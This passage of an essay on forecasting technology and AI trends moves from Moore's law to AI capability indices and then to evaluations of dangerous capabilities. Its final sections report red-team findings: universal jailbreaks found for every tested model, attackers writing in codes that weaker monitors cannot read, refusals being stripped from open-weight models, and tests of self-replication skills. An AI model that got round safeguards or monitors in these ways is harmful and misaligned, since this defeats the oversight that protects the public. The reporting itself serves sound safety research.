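If each technique's ceiling is 32 times the last and successors arrive every ten years, the total doubles every two years. If the next ceiling is only eight times as high, the doubling time rises to 3.3 years. If a successor arrives four years late, the total stays at a quarter of what the old trend predicted, even if later successors arrive at ten-year intervals.

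The formula doesn't explain why r and T should stay constant. Each technique needs a successor, and someone has to pay for it. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, so each generation of chips needs a larger market than the last.

Engineers also often misjudge when a technique will reach its limits. They expected photolithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and Mollick recounts that some firms developed expensive replacements. But improvements to photolithography kept it in use.

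The chip-industry executive Walden Rhines argues in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that the inflation-adjusted cost of a switch followed one learning curve from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits. He calls such curves nearly a law of nature. But a learning curve is a form of Wright's law, so the cost falls steadily only if production grows exponentially, which depends on customers.

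### A shared target

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore used his law not only to forecast but also to push new products, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines in time, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up technology roadmaps, published schedules of what each part of chip production must achieve by which year.

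*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes an effort, chaired by Moore in 1992, in which about 200 people from companies, universities and government planned five generations of chips, up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, and allotted 35% to lithography. The 1994 edition of the roadmap assumed that complexity would keep growing fourfold every three years for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants couldn't agree on a slower rate. Companies then based their development plans on the roadmap, and the US government used it to set funding priorities.

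A forecast can help bring about what it predicts, because a supplier that expects its customers to need a machine in 2001 can start work on it in 1995. But this can't have started the trend, which was already about 30 years old in 1992. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone was planning their business around his 1975 forecast.

For the years in between, Mollick gives much of the credit to competition from Japan. American firms tried to prepare for the 256K generation of memory chips while still developing the 64K generation, and ran into delays. Before foreign competition, such delays would have postponed the whole generation. But Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took control of it, so a company could lose as badly by moving faster than the trend as by moving more slowly.

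Coordination sustains a trend only as long as the participants expect to profit from keeping up. In 1991, a workshop sponsored by government and industry laid out a plan to make chips with 0.12-micron features by 2000. People in the industry generally thought this was possible but questioned whether it would be profitable, and the 1992 roadmap scheduled those features for 2004.

### Rising research effort

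Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, measured as the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

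The size of the increase depends on which research spending is counted. For example, 75% of Intel's patents were in semiconductors in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so a large part of its later research may have had little to do with transistor counts. Depending on how they adjusted for this, Bloom and colleagues got increases of between 8-fold and 26-fold across the industry. For Intel alone the increase was almost 350-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming, where research on corn seed rose 23-fold while yields kept growing at a fairly steady rate.

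What would have happened without the extra research? Suppose that improvements get harder to find as transistor counts rise, at a rate that matches the industry's record. If research effort then stops growing, the growth rate after t years is

35% / (1 + 0.068 × t)

Had research effort stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate of transistor counts would have halved about every 15 years, and counts would have risen by a factor of roughly a thousand by 2014 instead of about three million. This rough illustration suggests that a trend sustained by rising inputs would slow gradually when those inputs level off. Inputs can't rise this fast forever, because research spending that doubles every ten years eventually outgrows the industry that pays for it.

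Better tools can replace some of the extra people needed to keep a trend going. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) points out that a chip with twice as many transistors once took twice as many engineers to design. From the 1980s, design software let engineers work on the upper levels of a design and leave the details to the computer. Without this software, the trend would have stopped in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors per chip, by the post's estimate.

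### Averaging over many parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a mathematical reason why progress can look smooth. They model a technology as n components, each with a cost. Changing one component affects d components, counting itself. Each attempt at innovation has three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d components that it affects.
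3. Keep the change if their total cost falls, and otherwise discard it.

With a single component whose new cost c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that an attempt succeeds is c, and a success cuts the cost by half on average. So the cost changes by about −c²/2 per attempt, and after many attempts it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. In the general case

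c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and t₀ is a constant that sets how long the slow start lasts. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts eventually cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure for real technologies.

The long-run rate of improvement depends on how many other components each component affects, not on n, the total number of components. A modular design therefore improves faster, because engineers can change one part without disturbing the rest.

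When components differ in how many others they affect, the slowest to improve eventually dominate the cost. In one simulated design with seven components, four were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell steadily because the fluctuations in their costs averaged out. In another, one component was much slower than the rest, and the total cost stalled for long periods and then dropped suddenly.

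The model helps explain why trends are smooth, but not why they are exponential. As with Wright's law, an exponential trend requires exponentially growing effort. When γd is 3, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. A smooth exponential trend therefore depends on both averaging and rising research effort.

Engineers can replace one component after another without changing a trend's long-run slope, as long as the new parts depend on each other in the same way. A paradigm shift may change those dependencies, and McNerney and colleagues expect the slope to change with them. They proposed testing this on historical designs but had not yet done so. Their model also assumes blind trial and error, while real engineers learn from earlier attempts.

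### Clock speed and transistor count

Chips provide a good test because two of their trends looked equally reliable in 2000, and only one of them lasted.

A transistor uses power each time it switches on and off. For one transistor the power is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k. C and V each fall to 1/k of their old values, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power becomes

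(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The transistor's area also falls to 1/k², so the heat from each square millimeter stays the same. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, let engineers fit in more transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. EEJournal notes that many articles wrongly credit Moore's law with the resulting gains in speed and power efficiency.

It broke down because engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and the leak grows rapidly as the voltage needed to switch it on falls. If V stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit into the same area. Manufacturers typically shrink dimensions by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, so the heat per square millimeter would double each time. By about 2005 they had largely stopped raising clock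 speeds and were using the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip.

Processor clock speed rose from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. A forecaster who extended that trend to 2024 would have predicted almost 4,000 gigahertz. Processors in 2024 ran at a few gigahertz, so the forecast would have been hundreds of times too high.

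Transistor count did far better. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and doubling every two years gives 172 billion by 2024. NVIDIA's Blackwell processor, announced that year, has 208 billion. It consists of two pieces of silicon, each much larger than a Pentium 4, but even one piece, with 104 billion transistors, is within a factor of two of the forecast.

In 2000, someone who had only the graphs of clock speed and transistor count had no good reason to trust one trend over the other. To choose correctly, they had to know that increases in clock speed depended on lowering the voltage and increases in transistor count did not. They didn't need to predict multi-core processors or Blackwell. This example strongly supports forecasting under stated conditions, because a little physics was enough to pick the right trend.

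Even the successful forecast left out something important. After 2005, more transistors no longer meant that every program ran faster. If a fraction p of a program's work has to run one step after another, then n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

a result known as Amdahl's law. A program with p = 0.1 can never run more than ten times as fast, however many cores it has. Neural networks happened to suit the new chips, because most of their work is multiplying matrices, which many cores can do at once. A forecaster who worried about a danger that depended on the speed of step-by-step calculation would have been misled by a perfect forecast of transistor count.

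### Moore's law in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers are still introducing new techniques. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC's N2 process replaces the transistor design the company had used for years with one in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel. All About Industries' *Why TSMC is not only relying on transistor size* reports that this allows higher density and better energy efficiency. But the gains from each generation have become smaller. The densest chips on sale in late 2025 had only about 35% more transistors per square millimeter than Apple's M1 of 2020. At that rate, density doubles every 11 or 12 years. *The end of Moore’s Law?*, by the technology investor Kressel, reports a similar industry forecast of one doubling in ten years.

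The number of transistors in a processor has grown much faster than transistor density because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package, so whether Moore's law still holds depends partly on what counts as one chip.

The economic version of the law, in which each component keeps getting cheaper, has held up less well. According to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers cost $18,000 to $20,000 and its N2 wafers about $30,000, while a wafer cost under $5,000 ten years earlier. At those prices, N2 density has to rise by at least half to keep the price of a transistor constant, but the memory cells on N2 chips are less than 20% denser. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites an analysis in which the cost per transistor hasn't fallen in over a decade. Bajarin (2026), in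 *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that it was flat for years and is now rising. The wafer prices come from press reports and include TSMC's profit, so they may overstate the rise in its production costs.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. So even this trend looks smooth only over several chip generations. It had seemed to be slowing when Grace (2017) found that a tenfold fall in the price of computing, which used to take about four years, was taking more like twelve. At Epoch AI's rate, a tenfold fall takes just under six years, though the two estimates cover different hardware.

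*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures progress from the mid-2000s through 2025 in the chips that most AI developers use.

| Measure | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years |
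| Release price | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 15 years |

Much of the gain came from specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA's version of the trend, "Huang's law", is almost twice as fast because it also includes the gain from moving from 16-bit numbers to 4-bit ones. That gain will soon run out, since developers can halve 4 bits only twice more. Memory has improved less than half as fast as 16-bit computation, so a forecast of raw operations may overstate what a chip can do when it has to wait for data.

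### When to stop extrapolating

If successive S-curves sustain a trend, a forecaster should look for a successor technique that already works in a laboratory and a company that plans to pay for it. Without both, the trend may stall suddenly, as the airspeed record did. If the trend comes mostly from rising budgets, it is better to forecast the budgets first, and the trend will probably level off gradually. Averaging is a reason to expect a trend to continue as parts are replaced, but it gives little reason to expect the same slope after a paradigm shift.

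Thousands of engineers treated Moore's forecast as a shared target and worked to meet it, so its success is weaker evidence for extrapolating trends that nobody is trying to maintain. A forecast of danger, by contrast, may fail because people believed it and acted to prevent the harm.

People can also slow a trend on purpose. NVIDIA gave lower priority to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need more than AI developers do, and it improved more slowly than the rest. Governments can slow a trend for some buyers. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the chips restricted by US export controls were 23.6 times as powerful as those that affected countries could still buy, and that a recent rule change would cut this ratio to 3.54.

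One company usually can't stop a trend, as the American memory makers found when their Japanese competitors kept going. But Kressel notes that only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, has a near monopoly on the lithography machines they need. A few companies or governments could therefore end the growth in computing power long before it reaches physical limits, and extrapolating past growth can't show whether they will.

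## What AI trends did when training methods changed

Companies can speed up a trend as well as slow it down. AI developers sped up the growth in computation used for training around 2010, when they adopted deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Its results improve more reliably with extra computation than those of earlier methods did. According to Epoch AI's 2022 figures, the computation used to train the largest models doubled about every 20 months before the change and about every six months after it.

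The old rate was close to that of Moore's law, so better chips alone could account for most of it. The new rate is fourfold growth a year, much faster than better chips alone could produce. Developers reached it mostly by spending more to run more chips for longer.

Extending the old trend from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted about 150-fold growth in compute. At the new rate, compute grew about 17-million-fold, which would have taken until 2050 on the old trend. Compute kept growing after deep learning arrived, but the slope of the trend more than tripled.

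In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. As developers adopted it over the next few years, compute kept growing at the new rate, doubling about every six months. So this trend, at least, can continue through a change in network design. That isn't surprising, since compute depends on budgets and chips, and a developer can spend the same money on a transformer or an older kind of network.

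It is less clear whether compute has kept growing at that rate since reasoning models appeared. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 would reach about 10²⁷ by 2026. Other companies may be training larger models, so the trend for the largest runs may still hold. But outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute, which makes the recent points on their charts less reliable.

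### The acceleration of 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up at around that time. The estimated size of the change depends on whether models are separated by type. When Epoch AI separated record-setting models this way, it found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6. In another analysis, Epoch AI tracked the best score over time, regardless of model type, and found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024.

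The two analyses divide the models differently. The analysis by type puts GPT-4.5 in the slow group, although it came out five months after o1-mini, and the analysis by date puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the fast period, although it was not a reasoning model. The analysis by date also goes back to before GPT-4 and stops at the end of 2025, while the one by type includes models from 2026. The first reasoning models started with a jump, as o1-mini scored 136.6 when the previous record was 130. Sorting by type leaves that jump out of both slopes.

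The April date suggests that reasoning models did not cause the whole acceleration, since o1-preview came out five months later. Epoch AI's scores suggest that non-reasoning models had also started improving faster. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by another 11 over the next year. Developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning on these models. But the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from about 121 to 130, so a slope measured over a single year is uncertain.

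The break could have thrown a forecast off by more than three years. Someone who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 and extended the slower trend of 6 points a year would have expected a score of 162.5 in late 2029. Claude Fable 5 reached that score in June 2026.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of blog posts begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 break in the trend occurred at OpenAI rather than across the industry. OpenAI's models began improving faster, overtook the others and so set the record scores. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account, with Anthropic's best models gaining about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5.

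Many people attribute the later speed-up to AI agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suspects it came from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made a year later. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can make that switch only once, while help from AI agents could keep growing.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily settle this, partly because it's hard to tell a jump from a change of slope. METR has published a graph of scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a recent trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph and found that the points also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

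### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested more systematically whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures. In the formulas below, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Single line | a + bt |
| Two lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b allowed to change once |
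| Slowly accelerating | a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI tested each curve by hindcasting, adding one observation at a time to the data it fitted. It decided in advance that its main criterion would be the error over the following six months. To see which rankings were fragile, it also dropped individual observations and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

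On the first three measures, the two lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. Nobody could have drawn the second line before reasoning models existed, so its success doesn't mean that a forecaster in early 2024 could have predicted the change.

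The single line did best on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not made this kind of task a focus of reinforcement learning, so the slope showed no clear change on the one measure that the new training method had largely not targeted. That is suggestive, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

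The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so both are easy to use for reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, such as giving good advice or running a long negotiation. Forecasters should be careful about applying the faster rate to dangers that depend on such tasks.

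### METR's time horizons

When METR first estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a later estimate of about 3.5 months, which supported this guess.

Halving the doubling time is a 100% acceleration. Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months. The two estimates use different data, because METR fitted its new line to recent models alone. Over three years, the difference is large, since horizons grow about 150-fold if they double every 5 months and about 1,250-fold if they double every 3.5 months.

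For a given set of models, the doubling time of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human task times than the horizons themselves are. METR treats the time a human expert needs for each task as exactly known, though for some tasks it had few successful attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the experts' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two experts would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when the trend reaches a given horizon by about four months.

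The slope could still be biased if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

A bigger worry is that the tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at an 80% success rate with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. Part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into horizons. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the growth rate for real work is uncertain too.

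### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

The third change came in February 2026, when the yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss went from about 0.022 to about 0.156, a ratio of roughly seven. Cotra and Denain left the company's unreleased internal model out of their fit. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

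Cotra and Denain regard the acceleration as striking because standard scaling laws would lead one to expect a slowdown. A scaling law relates loss L to effective compute C:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the lowest loss any model could reach on that text, and A and α are constants. If C grows at a steady exponential rate g, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −α × g × (L − E)

The loss L falls more slowly as it gets closer to E. For it to fall seven times as fast from the same level, g has to be seven times as large.

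How implausible this is depends on the earlier growth rate. If effective compute for OpenAI's base models had been growing sixfold a year, it would now have to grow about 280,000-fold a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.4-fold a year, it would now have to grow about tenfold, which is close to the pace of the whole field in recent years. On this formula, the bend makes sense only if OpenAI's pretraining had barely been advancing.

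gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is what happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. So the company may have fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the ordinary progress that had built up in the meantime, and then trained larger models on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR's analysis should have included it as the explanation to beat.

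OpenAI's figures support the idea of a backlog. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 have similar losses, though GPT-5.5 came out 14 months later. The loss fell by 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only by about 0.04 a year on average between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model that had reached a loss of about 0.76 by November 2026.

Anthropic didn't stall the way OpenAI did, so its curve is evidence on the same question. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that OpenAI's earlier flat curve may explain part of the difference. That fits gw's account of the sharp bend at OpenAI, but a backlog at OpenAI can't explain Anthropic's apparent speedup.

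It should be possible to tell the two explanations apart in 2027. If gw is right, the fall should slow down as the backlog runs out. Pachocki expects the opposite, with AI contributing to a burst of advances in pretraining. Until then, a forecaster who extends the steep line is also making an assumption about what caused it.

A measurement problem may also have made the earlier curve too flat. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is an average over tokens, the pieces of words that a model's software cuts a text into. OpenAI changed how it cuts text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's prediction loss over a whole text totals 900. With 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.9. If the new method cuts the same text into 900 longer tokens, the log-perplexity rises to 1.0, though the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions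 a concern that the chart may not correct for this. An uncorrected change could hide progress in 2024, but it couldn't produce a bend in 2026.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bends in early 2026, though METR's researchers would have expected a bend if pretraining loss reflects intelligence. In a research note of December 5, summarized by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example by reasoning through many steps before they answer, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly changes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

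On this account, a capability score is roughly the sum of a part from pretraining and a part from the use of long outputs. At OpenAI, long outputs supplied most of the growth from 2024 to 2025. In 2026, growth from pretraining sped up, and growth from long outputs must have slowed, because the total stayed on its earlier trend. The total was steadier than either part, which is somewhat reassuring for people who forecast from the trend, but there is no known reason why the two parts should keep offsetting each other.

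Four OpenAI models show the separation. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and Faisal reports the figures. The last column adds Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version | Epoch AI's ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.903 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.903 | 142.5 | 143 |
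| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. This matters for proposals to limit loss, because a ranking by loss would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3. The pattern is milder in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

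Loss still partly predicts capability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for capability but not a maximum. Raschka's simple explanation is that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to a task.

However, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is not a reliable guide to how many ECI points a given fall adds. If a fall of 0.027 always added ten points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add almost 60 points a year, but OpenAI's best ECI score rose by only about 5 points from February to July 2026. Some of GPT-4.5's advantage probably came from better training after pretraining, and the benchmarks may no longer separate the best models well.

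After the 2024 change, capability scores rose faster, while OpenAI's pretraining loss showed little of its earlier downward trend until 2026. The earlier relation between the two measures no longer held. In 2026 the loss curve bent, but the ECI kept rising at the same rate.

### Scales without a natural unit

All these comparisons of ECI slopes are open to the objection that capability has no natural unit, whereas compute is measured in operations and task length in minutes. A model that scores higher on the index is probably more capable, but a step from 130 to 140 may not be as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160.

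Some choices of unit are harmless, because a straight trend stays straight when every score is multiplied by the same number. On an earlier version of its scale, Epoch AI put the average improvement at about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That distance is about 12 points on the current scale.

The choice of scale can change a forecast. Suppose the best model scores 136 one year and 150 the next, and that some danger begins at 178. A straight line through the two scores reaches 178 in two more years. Now replace each score C with 2^((C − 136)/14). The models stay in the same order, but the two scores become 1 and 2, and the danger begins at 8. A straight line on this scale takes six more years to reach the danger. The two scores give no reason to prefer either scale. The best argument for using one is that straight lines on it have predicted later models well,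 but that may not hold for a new training method.

The objection is weaker against sharp breaks. If growth suddenly goes from a slope of s₁ to a slope of s₂ when capability is at C*, then on any smooth new scale f(C) the slopes on either side of the break are

f′(C*) × s₁ and f′(C*) × s₂

and their ratio is still s₂/s₁. Rescaling can straighten a gradual curve, but it can't remove a sudden bend or a jump. That helps the case for a real change in 2024 only if the change was sudden, and Epoch AI's test couldn't rule out the gradual curves.

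The same reasoning makes the absence of a break in 2026 more informative. If capability depended smoothly on pretraining loss alone, a sevenfold change in the slope of OpenAI's loss trend would produce a sevenfold change in the slope of its models' scores, whatever unit the scores use. A change that large would be hard to miss even in noisy data, so something besides loss must strongly influence the scores.

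Time horizons have a natural unit, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The best models crossed that range roughly between 2023 and the end of 2024, so their horizons should have grown unusually fast then and more slowly afterwards. Instead, growth sped up at about the time they left the range. The uneven scale therefore probably makes the 2024 acceleration look smaller than it was.

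## Whether dangerous properties follow capability trends

A forecaster who knows how fast AI capability is growing must also find out whether danger grows with it. Dangerous capabilities mostly grow with overall capability, but the strength of safeguards depends far more on how much work companies put into them, and trends in some kinds of misbehavior have reversed when training methods changed.

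### Hacking, biology and self-replication

The best trend data on a dangerous capability come from hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives time horizons for tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The best models' 50% horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The report estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months at most.

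The UK AI Security Institute soon had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, this time for 80% horizons. Over two years, that is 34-fold growth instead of the eightfold growth implied by the earlier estimate. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also exceeded this faster trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. On the 4.7-month trend, models would have needed almost two years from that date to reach eight hours. Less than a year after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt.

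The UK AI Security Institute can't tell whether these two models mark a new, faster trend, partly because it is running out of hard tasks; its longest takes 12 hours. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit the models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. The figures therefore understate what the models can do.

So far, hacking skill has kept pace with general capability. METR's data imply that horizons on ordinary software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months for hacking. Hacking is largely a kind of programming, so the reinforcement learning that improved one probably improved the other. A forecaster in 2024 who assumed that hacking would speed up whenever programming did would have been about right.

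Models have also advanced quickly in biology. In 2022 they scored about 40% below biologists with PhDs on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% above them. In one of the institute's studies, novices who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

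An average score can still be a poor guide to danger. On 11 tests of skills that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. But models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. Suppose the success rates at four independent stages are 95%, 95%, 45% and 5%. The average is 60%, but the chance of passing all four is only about 2%. If the last rate rises to 80%, the average rises by about a third, to 79%, while the chance of passing all four rises 16-fold, to 32%. To predict such a jump, a forecaster has to know at which stage the models fail most often.

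The hazard threshold for hacking is uncertain too. Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks on two small company networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. However, nobody was defending those networks, and the model started with access to them, so the UK AI Security Institute doesn't claim to know when AI will be able to successfully attack a defended system.

### Safeguards

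To test safeguards, the institute's experts look for a "universal jailbreak", a way of asking that makes a model answer a wide range of requests its developer trained it to refuse. They have found one for every system they have tested, but some took much longer than others. For questions about biological misuse, finding one took an expert ten minutes on one leading model and over seven hours on another released six months later.

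Those two results don't establish a general trend, although one could calculate from them that safeguards double in strength about every five weeks. Other recent models still gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and even well-defended models were often easier to break on subjects other than biology. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company has put into its defenses.

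It also compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even make a model harder to protect, since an attacker may write in a code that the model can decode but a weaker monitoring program can't. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the monitoring.

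A forecaster would do better to ask which dangers companies are paying to defend against than to extend a capability trend. Even strong safeguards may only delay the danger, because building a model with a given capability keeps getting cheaper, and the next developer to build one may not add safeguards.

### Truthfulness and inverse scaling

Researchers have looked for trends in misbehaviour since at least 2021, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception or superstition. Larger models were generally less truthful. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) answered truthfully 17 percentage points less often than one with 125 million.

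Anyone who extended that trend would have expected more capable models to tell more falsehoods. But Lin and colleagues attributed the trend to training models to predict text from the web, which teaches them to reproduce what people commonly write, including their mistakes. Larger models do this better, so the researchers suggested that training with an objective other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making models larger.

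In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning to give answers people preferred. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. GPT-4 showed the same pattern a year later. It was only slightly more truthful than GPT-3.5 after pretraining alone, but much more truthful after reinforcement learning.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. In one of them, called hindsight neglect, a model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5. The average result is

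0.9 × (−$100) + 0.1 × $5 = −$89.50

so the bet was a bad decision even if the player happened to win. The model first saw several solved examples, in which the good bets had all won and the bad bets had all lost. It could get every example right by checking only who won. In the test questions, good bets lost and bad bets won.

Small models scored at about chance. Larger ones learned the shortcut from the examples and scored below chance. GPT-4 based its answers on the odds and got every question right. Researchers at Google had already found similar reversals on 6 of the 11 tasks, where performance recovered with their largest model, PaLM.

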